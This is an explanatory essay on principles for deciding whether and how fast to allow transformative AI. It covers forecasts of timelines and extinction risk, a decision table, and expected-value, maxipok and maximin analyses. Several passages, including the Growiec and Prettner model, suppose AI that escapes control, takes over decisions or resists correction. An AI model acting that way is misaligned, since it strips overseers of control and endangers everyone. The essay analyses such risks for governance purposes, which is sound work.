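# Choosing principles for governing transformative AI when civilisation could be lost

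## The decision, the possible outcomes and what is unknown

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. It could make people much richer and healthier. It could also escape human control and destroy civilisation, or protect civilisation from some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic. Governments have to decide whether companies may build it, and how fast, before anyone knows which of these will happen. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed principles for such choices, but these often lead to different policies.

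The choice is already pressing. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers at AI companies who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Three months earlier, the United States had issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) recounts. That directive came after the models' release, but a government deciding whether to allow transformative AI at all has to choose before the system exists and can be tested.

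### Transformative AI, existential catastrophe and two kinds of danger

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the term misunderstand it. The definition specifies how large the effect must be, but not how the AI works or whether the change is good. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), AI surveillance could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent and still fall far short of the required size.

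An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of civilisation's potential. Humanity could survive and still suffer such a loss, for instance under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes, covers both the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), defines it as a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would not meet either definition if the survivors could rebuild.

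Dangers of this size come in two forms, a distinction usually credited to Bostrom. The first, state risk, builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, each year that nuclear arsenals exist brings some chance of war. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year, the probability of catastrophe within *T* years is 1 − e^(−*hT*), where *hT* is the cumulative risk. If *h* is 0.1% a year, the probability is about 1% over a decade and about 9.5% over a century.

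Transition risk is the danger that comes from moving to a new level of technology. If switching on the first superhuman AI carries a 5% chance of disaster, waiting ten years does not multiply that chance by ten, and may reduce it if researchers use the time to learn how to control such a system. Delay therefore looks sensible against a transition risk but harmful if it prolongs a state risk that the new technology would remove. Economists, including Trammell and Aschenbrenner, have built formal models of this tension. The state risks here are mostly other existential risks, meaning dangers that the governed AI does not cause, such as nuclear war or a pandemic engineered without its help.

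### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The 5% and the 0.1% above are made up, and economists have long asked whether anyone could replace such figures with real numbers. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, "a quantity susceptible of measurement", from uncertainty, which no one can measure. An insurer who knows how many houses burn down each year faces a risk. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction, with examples that ranged from less to more uncertain. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in this sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He counted the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as uncertain, and wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know."

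The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applies the distinction between risk and uncertainty to government rule-making and adds gradations. Uncertainty is bounded when officials know only that a probability lies within a range, such as 10% to 20%. If the range narrows to between 1.99% and 2%, the situation is practically one of risk, and if it widens to between 1% and 99%, the bounds hardly help. Ignorance is worse still, because officials cannot even list the possible harms. Bounded uncertainty can be quite manageable. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth having even though nobody can say where in that range the benefits lie. This method fails when the possible harms extend to human extinction and the range of benefits is also enormous.

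Deep uncertainty exists when decision-makers cannot agree on probabilities for the outcomes, or cannot justify them. It overlaps with Knight's idea of uncertainty but also covers disagreement within groups. Ten ministers may each be confident in a different probability, and so each see the problem as one of risk, while their cabinet has no agreed probability to act on. Transformative AI meets both conditions.

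### How far the forecasts disagree

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, drastically shortened its estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their largest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

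The revision was abrupt. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates "haven't changed much". Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of the degree of AI-driven acceleration they now infer from METR's figures.

Other informed people expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting geopolitical events). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about one chance in five by 2039. The panel's standard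 was easier than the AI Futures Project's in one respect, because a system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile rather than the best professional. But the system also had to be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, which pushes the date back somewhat, though hardly by decades.

The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's estimate, and recent experience counts against its later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to lean towards the earlier dates, but not to plan on them alone, because the last steps may not come as fast.

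Disagreement about danger is wider still, and there is no comparable record for correcting it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The survey included a question on the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers and found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Well-known individuals lie further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, at below 0.01%.

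Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at between 10% and 25%. That wording covers more than extinction, yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a 25% estimate from Amodei as a chance of extinction. The time frame can also change when an estimate is repeated. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone was ">10% within the next decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated this as a chance of destruction by 2030. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks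 from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, but the study's threshold for "catastrophic" was far lower than the end of civilisation.

Forecasters give lower estimates when the question is precisely defined, but they still disagree. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 5% and 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the danger because it leaves society less time to adapt. This is useful to policymakers, who can know whether a policy raises or lowers the risk without knowing how large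 the risk is. The medians hide disagreement among the forecasters, who also disagree about which scenario the world is in.

It is also hard to justify any of these numbers. Sunstein lists several reasons why a probability may have no basis: the event is new or unrepeatable, its causes interact in ways nobody can foresee, or the relevant factors are too many to identify in advance. All of them apply here. We have no earlier case of a species building machines more capable than itself, so we can't estimate how often this ends in disaster. Forecasters can earn trust on questions that resolve within months, but nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction. Shendruk goes further and objects that the popular figures rest on no data at all. Whether such estimates can still guide policy is a separate dispute.

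Asking AI systems for the number does not help much. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. However, 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

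### Why trial and error is not enough

Societies have regulated most new technologies without reliable estimates of the risks, by letting people try them and correcting the mistakes. When an airliner crashes, investigators work out why, regulators can ground that model, and later aircraft are safer. This method works only if each failure is limited and somebody is left to learn from it, which would not be the case after an existential catastrophe.

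Smaller accidents could plausibly come first and give warning, but how much that would help depends on whether they resemble the much larger failure. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put a 62% chance on AI causing, by 2050, an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Some panellists expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything far larger could happen. The panellists most often expected the events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The lessons from fixing those problems, such as how to protect power grids, may be of little use in dealing with an AI system that resists correction.

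A step can also become irreversible before any harm occurs. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. After that, no single government could undo the decision to build it. Waiting can be irreversible too, because a pandemic that advanced AI would have stopped could end civilisation while the ban is in place.

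### What a governing principle has to supply

Suppose a company applies for permission to train an AI system that will carry out most of its future AI research. To be useful to the official who receives the application, a principle must give a rule for comparing policies, so that the official can rank approval, refusal and approval with conditions even though each is best under some circumstances. It must also specify a trigger, the evidence or event that makes the rule apply, because no agency can treat every software release as a possible threat to civilisation. A trigger might be a level of measured capability, or a test in which a model evades its operators' control.

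The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose no one can show that an AI system is safe or that it is dangerous. If the company must prove safety, the decision goes against the company; if the official must prove danger, it goes against the official. Two governments with the same beliefs about AI could therefore reach opposite decisions solely because they assign the burden of proof differently.

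Finally, the principle needs to allow decisions to be revised. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved substantially in under three months, and a rule written around the August dates would have been out of date by November. Sunstein notes that as information arrives, ignorance can become uncertainty and uncertainty can become measurable risk, which may favour waiting. Guidance in force until 2023 allowed United States agencies to defer a decision while they gathered data, but stated that delay has costs. In principle an agency would weigh those costs against the benefits of waiting, but that calculation requires the information it lacks.

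### A decision table

A small table of three policies and three states of the world lets us compare the principles on a single problem. The AI is controllable in state A but not in state B. In state C, another catastrophe arrives that advanced AI would have prevented. Outcomes are scored from 0, where civilisation is lost, to 100, the best that can happen. The scores are invented for illustration.

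| Policy | A: the AI is controllable | B: the AI is not controllable | C: another catastrophe arrives that advanced AI would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Proceed in stages | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| Stop | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Proceeding means letting companies build as fast as they can. In A, this brings the full benefits early, so the score is 100. In B, the system escapes control and civilisation is lost, so the score is 0. In C, the other catastrophe comes, but the AI is ready and averts it. The effort and the damage along the way lower the score to 90.

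Proceeding in stages means building a little, testing, and continuing only if the tests go well. In A the tests go well and the world gets nearly all the benefit, somewhat later, so the outcome is 90. In B the trouble appears partway through. Developers stop in time to save civilisation, but only after serious and lasting damage, and the outcome is 40, worse than if they had never begun. In C the catastrophe strikes when the AI is half-built. The AI reduces the damage, and civilisation survives in a battered state, with an outcome of 60.

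Stopping scores 60 in A because life goes on without the gains that AI would have brought. It also scores 60 in B, since an AI that nobody builds does no harm. People living under the ban might never find out whether they were in A or B. Stopping scores 0 in C because the world lacks the one defence that would have worked against the catastrophe.

The table simplifies by treating the AI in C as controllable. In reality, an uncontrollable AI and a separate catastrophe could threaten the same generation. The spacing of the scores also reflects a moral judgment. Someone who cares mainly about the vast number of people who might live in the future could score stopping in state A at 99, because a civilisation that survives can still build AI later. Someone who cares only about people now alive, many of whom might die of diseases that AI could have cured, could score it far below 60.

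The table also gives no probabilities for A, B and C, and they can't be taken directly from published forecasts. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% has usually combined a guess about whether the AI would be controllable with a guess about what governments will do, and the table needs only the first. The nearest evidence for state C is the expert panel's estimate of catastrophe from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 10% for catastrophes related to AI. Both figures concern the death of a tenth of humanity, a far lower threshold than the loss of civilisation, and neither separates out the catastrophes that an advanced AI could have prevented.

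## Weighing expected gains against the chance of extinction

Under the expected value rule, a government chooses the policy with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. Officials already use a version of it, cost-benefit analysis, for matters such as road safety and air pollution. They estimate how many lives a regulation would save, put a money value on those lives and compare the total with the cost. To use the rule for transformative AI, they need a probability for every state of the world and a value for every outcome, including the end of civilisation.

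### Applying the rule to the decision table

Suppose state C, the catastrophe that advanced AI would have prevented, has a probability of 10%. Write *b* for the probability of state B, in which the AI is not controllable. State A then has a probability of 0.9 − *b*, and the three policies have these expected values:

- Proceed: 100(0.9 − *b*) + 0*b* + 90(0.1) = 99 − 100*b*
- Proceed in stages: 90(0.9 − *b*) + 40*b* + 60(0.1) = 87 − 50*b*
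- Stop: 60(0.9 − *b*) + 60*b* + 0(0.1) = 54

Staging beats proceeding when *b* exceeds 24%, because 87 − 50*b* is then greater than 99 − 100*b*. Stopping beats staging only when *b* exceeds 66%, because 54 is then greater than 87 − 50*b*. If *b* is 10%, proceeding averages 89, staging 82 and stopping 54.

Other existential risks strengthen the case for building. Each extra percentage point of probability on C raises the threshold for staging by 0.4 points and the threshold for stopping by 0.6 points. Once C is more than 25% likely, stopping can't be the best policy, even if the AI is certain to be uncontrollable whenever C does not occur.

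These thresholds depend on invented scores. Economists have tried to replace them with scores estimated from how people value money and their own lives.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined a benevolent planner who decides how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a proportion *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. The planner should carry on as long as

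*δ* · *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life from one more year of AI, and the right side is the gain in consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Jones sets *g* at 10%, five times the historical American growth rate. If *δ* is 2%, the expected loss is 12% against a gain of 10%, and the planner never switches the AI on. If *δ* is 1%, the loss is only 6% and the planner starts.

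How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, *γ*. As consumption grows, a year of life becomes worth more relative to extra goods, so *v* rises, and at *δ* = 1% the planner stops when *v* reaches 10. If *γ* is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If *γ* is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

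The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling whenever *γ* is above 1. With *γ* at 2, Jones's assumptions put the average American's well-being today at 6 and the ceiling at 7, so even infinite wealth could add only one point, while extinction would remove six.

Jones also considers a transition risk, in which the AI either kills everyone as soon as it is switched on or never does. The planner accepts any risk that keeps the expected value with AI at least equal to the value without it. The highest acceptable chances of extinction are as follows.

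| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Moving from 6 to 7 on the scale would justify a one-in-seven chance of death, or about 14%, because a six-in-seven chance of 7 has the same expected value as a certain 6. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people half of that benefit anyway, once later gains are discounted, so the acceptable risk is halved to the 7.1% ceiling in the middle row.

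Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because their value is not subject to the ceiling that limits the value of extra consumption. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. A person with plenty of goods gains little from more of them but a lot from a second century of life. Extinction and ordinary mortality also both take away years of life, so the planner can trade one risk directly against the other. At *γ* = 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

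The case for accepting a substantial risk therefore depends mainly on medical gains, unless one accepts log utility. Jones finds log utility unappealing because when *γ* is 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. The medical argument also has a weakness, because the planner must choose between this AI now and no such AI ever. If researchers could make the AI safer first, or find many of the cures with less dangerous systems, taking the risk would gain only an earlier start. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the danger can still be reduced, a choice that Bostrom modelled in 2026.

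### Why another model gives a much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a stricter definition of transformative AI, requiring machines to do every economically valuable task better than people. They divide the path to disaster into steps. Such AI has to arrive (probability *p*₁) and take over society's main decisions (*p*₂). Its goals may be wrong from the start (*p*₃). If they are right at first, the AI may still be unable to correct them when circumstances change (*p*₄), a defect known as non-corrigibility. The total probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

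*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Someone who gives every step a 50% probability gets a total of about 19%. Someone who is sure the AI will arrive, but gives a takeover only a 30% chance, can get almost the same total. The two should expect different benefits, because growth in the model becomes explosive only after a takeover.

The last term covers disasters that come long after AI seems to have succeeded. For instance, the AI might produce a pollutant whose danger nobody recognises until much later, and resist changing course. Or it might stop working after people have become unable to run the economy without it.

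In the main example, *γ* is 1.5, the planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year, and AI raises growth to 30% a year. The planner then accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts AI only when extinction is at least 196 years away. If the hazard rate keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner rejects AI altogether. With log utility instead, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction.

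The 0.28% limit is surprisingly low for a planner who is less risk-averse than the one in Jones's middle row and expects faster growth. It is low because Growiec and Prettner value life much more highly than Jones does. They set well-being at zero when a person consumes the bare minimum for survival, and their results correspond to present consumption about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using 6 in Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

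Jones's figure is the better guide to how people trade money against their own safety, and a government would struggle to defend 0.28% on those grounds. It could still defend a low limit by arguing that extinction is much worse than the sum of individual deaths. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though he notes that many people disagree.

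### Paying to make AI safer

A government that can't or doesn't want to stop AI can still spend money on reducing the danger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value that United States agencies place on a life in ordinary safety regulation, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year, before accounting for how well the spending works. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

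To allow for effectiveness, Jones derives a formula for the best share of income to spend, *s*:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is again measured in years of consumption, but it now covers an average American's whole remaining life and is about 180 years. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so even these cautious figures justify spending 1.8% of GDP.

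The full model gives much larger amounts. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and safety work could remove at most half of this risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the chance of extinction to 0.67%. When Jones varies one assumption at a time, the best spending level ranges from 5.9% of GDP, if safety work can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

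Jones then ran ten million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs but zero in a third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For instance, lowering the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces the best amount from 15.8% to zero.

No one has good evidence about how effectively spending reduces the risk. Jones's assumption about what spending a year's GDP would achieve is a guess, so he tries many alternatives. The results make a good case for spending far more than governments do now and for finding out early whether the spending works, but they don't establish that 8% is the right amount.

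Growiec and Prettner instead calculate how much consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the danger completely. They report figures only for log utility, which makes the planner relatively tolerant of risk. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If there is a 1% chance that the AI is misaligned from the start, and a further 1% chance of a fatal failure after 50 years, the planner would still give up about 25%.

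The 87.5% figure is less strange than it looks, because an economy growing by 30% a year recovers from an eightfold cut in about seven years. But no government can buy complete safety. Jones's estimates are more useful for setting a budget because they account for how much risk the spending would remove.

### Counting future generations

Except in the 29.5% case, Jones's spending figures are based only on people alive today. This fits a person-affecting view, in which outcomes matter through their effects on particular people and creating more people has no value in itself. If future people count as well, extinction is a much greater loss, and delaying AI is a relatively small one.

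An official who gives full weight to the distant future might score staging at 99.5 and stopping at 99 in state A of the decision table, and leave the other scores unchanged. Staging then beats proceeding when *b* exceeds about 9% (down from 24%), and stopping beats staging when *b* exceeds about 31% (down from 66%).

Jones finds the same effect in his model, as long as AI does not lengthen lives. As the planner discounts the future less, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, even when AI would bring infinite consumption. If AI also halves mortality, the result reverses, and at a very low discount rate the planner accepts a 91% chance of extinction at *γ* = 2, because all future generations would live longer too. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Twice as many people are then alive at any time, so a planner who adds up everyone's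 well-being would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%.

This reversal depends on the assumption that people who refuse AI today will never live longer by other means. If they could reach the same lifespans two centuries later, a planner who cares about millions of years would lose almost nothing by waiting and would have no reason to accept such a risk.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argues that, because the future could be so large, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value on many theories of value. Bostrom therefore proposes maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to do the most good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It is easier to use than a full expected value calculation because it doesn't require scoring the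 outcomes in which civilisation survives.

In the decision table, staging is the only policy that never leads to a score of zero. A follower of maxipok would therefore choose it whenever B is possible at all. The expected value rule instead favours proceeding when B is unlikely. If *b* is 1%, proceeding averages 98 and staging 86.5.

Maxipok approximates the expected value rule well only if the futures in which civilisation survives are about equally good. In an example from Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a new world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% worse. Under maxipok, creating this government is the right choice, even though it lowers the expected value from 99% to 95% of what the future could have been worth. The example is relevant to AI because a permanent worldwide ban on it might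 require a government with similar powers.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more basic objection in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that a high existential risk makes reducing it less valuable, because a civilisation that survives this century will probably be destroyed soon afterwards. People who believe that the risk is high usually conclude instead that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

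His simplest model gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk *r*. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating it is worth only one century.

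Thorstad allows for the possibility that later centuries will be much better than this one. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 centuries like our own when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%.

Reducing a high risk of extinction can have enormous value if the danger will soon pass, an assumption Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. They should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and should make the most of the time left.

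Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. However, he sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, which is the most important argument here. His model with a constant *r* describes state risks. If the main danger is a transition risk from building the first uncontrollable AI, humanity faces it once, and cutting it by a given fraction is more valuable when the risk is higher. With a 20% risk this century and 0.1% in each later one, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth about 20 centuries. If the present risk is 2%, the same proportional cut is worth about two centuries.

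Uncertainty about future risk also weakens Thorstad's conclusion. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, suggests that even a constant yearly risk might be far below 0.1%. Low estimates of risk greatly increase the expected length of the future. Someone who thinks a risk of 20% per century and one of 0.1% per century are equally likely should expect about 500 more centuries, the average of 4 in the first case and 999 in the second.

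Thorstad's argument counts against making existential risk the only priority. It weakens the case for spending on AI safety much less, because Jones justifies large sums without counting future people.

### Infinite losses and tiny probabilities

The expected value rule can also break down mathematically. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a result about climate change, now known as the dismal theorem. It implies that, under certain assumptions, people should be willing to pay an unlimited amount today for slightly more consumption in the future.

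Weitzman assumes that *γ* is constant, so the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people approach total destitution. He also assumes that people have to use limited data to estimate how widely future outcomes vary. If *Y* is the logarithm of future consumption, the value of an extra unit is *e*^(−*γY*), which grows exponentially as *Y* falls. If *Y* follows a bell curve of known width, very low values of *Y* are so rare that the average value of an extra unit is finite. If people have to estimate the width, *Y* has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of very low values shrinks only as a power of their size. The value of an extra unit then grows faster than this probability shrinks, so its average is infinite.

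The theorem also requires that there be no limit on how bad losses can be and that people can reliably move consumption into the disastrous future. Weitzman recognised that the infinity disappears if one limits how bad a catastrophe can be, for instance by using the value people place on their own lives. The answer then depends heavily on that limit. Jones avoids the problem by giving extinction a well-being of zero, which is very bad but finite.

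Assuming an infinite loss would be implausible, and it wouldn't help choose an AI policy. Both proceeding and stopping could end in catastrophe, and if both have an expected value of minus infinity, the rule can't rank them. The theorem is better understood as a warning that analysts' conclusions may depend mostly on the worst outcomes they include, which are the ones they know least about.

Very large but finite stakes cause a related problem. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of making a quadrillion future lives possible. Its expected value is a thousand lives, so the rule favours it over saving 999 people for certain. Philosophers call this preference fanaticism, and most people find it unacceptable, partly because anyone can invent a story with a tiny probability and a large enough prize.

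Ignoring probabilities below some threshold would prevent this, but decisions would then depend on the period considered. A risk of one in a thousand per century is about one in 36 million per day. An official who ignored anything below one in a million would act on the risk when considering the century but dismiss it when considering each day. Capping the value of the future avoids this inconsistency, though someone has to choose the cap.

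Fanaticism is a serious objection to some arguments for funding projects that would barely change the risk. It is a weaker objection to regulating AI, because most of the probabilities in dispute are not tiny. The median estimate among researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%, far higher than the risk people accept when they fly.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject these calculations for a different reason. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government may restrict people's freedom only for reasons it can explain, and that nobody can explain the probabilities people have given for human extinction from AI.

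A forecast can rest on past cases, a theory or personal judgment. There are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, though none has struck in recorded history, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory exists for the loss of control over AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

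Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse. Overestimates of rare disasters can therefore go unnoticed. They also suspect that people who choose to work on AI risk were already more worried than average.

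These are good reasons to distrust any single number, but a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose a policy. With the scores in the decision table and a 10% chance of C, letting companies proceed makes sense only if B is less than 24% likely, and banning AI makes sense only if B is more than 66% likely. An official who chooses either policy is therefore acting on an assumption about the probability, even if it is never stated. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a claim about probability made without a record of similar cases.

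They recommend that governments adopt policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including when the risk is negligible. This is sensible where such policies exist, and it removes the need for a precise estimate. But it does not help an official who must approve or refuse a particular system, because the right decision may depend on where in that range the risk falls.

Even if the risk estimates are unreliable, officials can act without settling the dispute when all the estimates fall on the same side of the highest acceptable risk. In Jones's model, with *γ* at 2, 10% growth and no medical gains, that limit is 4.9%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is well below it, but the AI researchers' median of 5% is just above it. An official applying the expected value rule under these assumptions would have to decide which group to believe.

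## Choosing by the worst case

An official who can't tell which forecasters to believe could use rules that don't need probabilities. The best known are maximin, which compares the worst outcome of each policy, and minimax regret, which compares how far each policy could fall short of the best choice.

### Maximin and minimax regret

The score of policy *a* in state *s* is *u*(*a*, *s*). Under maximin, the official finds each policy's lowest score, min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*), and chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. In the decision table, the lowest scores are 0 for proceeding, 40 for staging and 0 for stopping, so the official chooses staging.

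Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same state:

*R*(*a*, *s*) = max over *a*′ of *u*(*a*′, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)

Under minimax regret, the official chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The best scores in states A, B and C are 100, 60 and 90.

| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
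| Proceed | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Proceed in stages | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Stop | 40 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Minimax regret also selects staging, but it requires more information than maximin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, whereas minimax regret requires scores that show how much better one outcome is than another, because regret is the difference between two scores. To choose staging by maximin, an official only has to judge that a damaged civilisation is better than none.

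Neither result depends much on how the official values future generations. Scoring staging at 99.5 and stopping at 99 in state A greatly lowered the thresholds for caution under the expected value rule, but it doesn't change any option's worst score or largest regret.

Maximin and minimax regret can disagree when the cautious option loses most of the benefits. Suppose slow inspections cut staging's score in A from 90 to 30. Its regret there is then 70, so minimax regret favours proceeding, whose largest regret is 60. Maximin still favours staging, because its worst score is 30 and the worst score for proceeding is 0.

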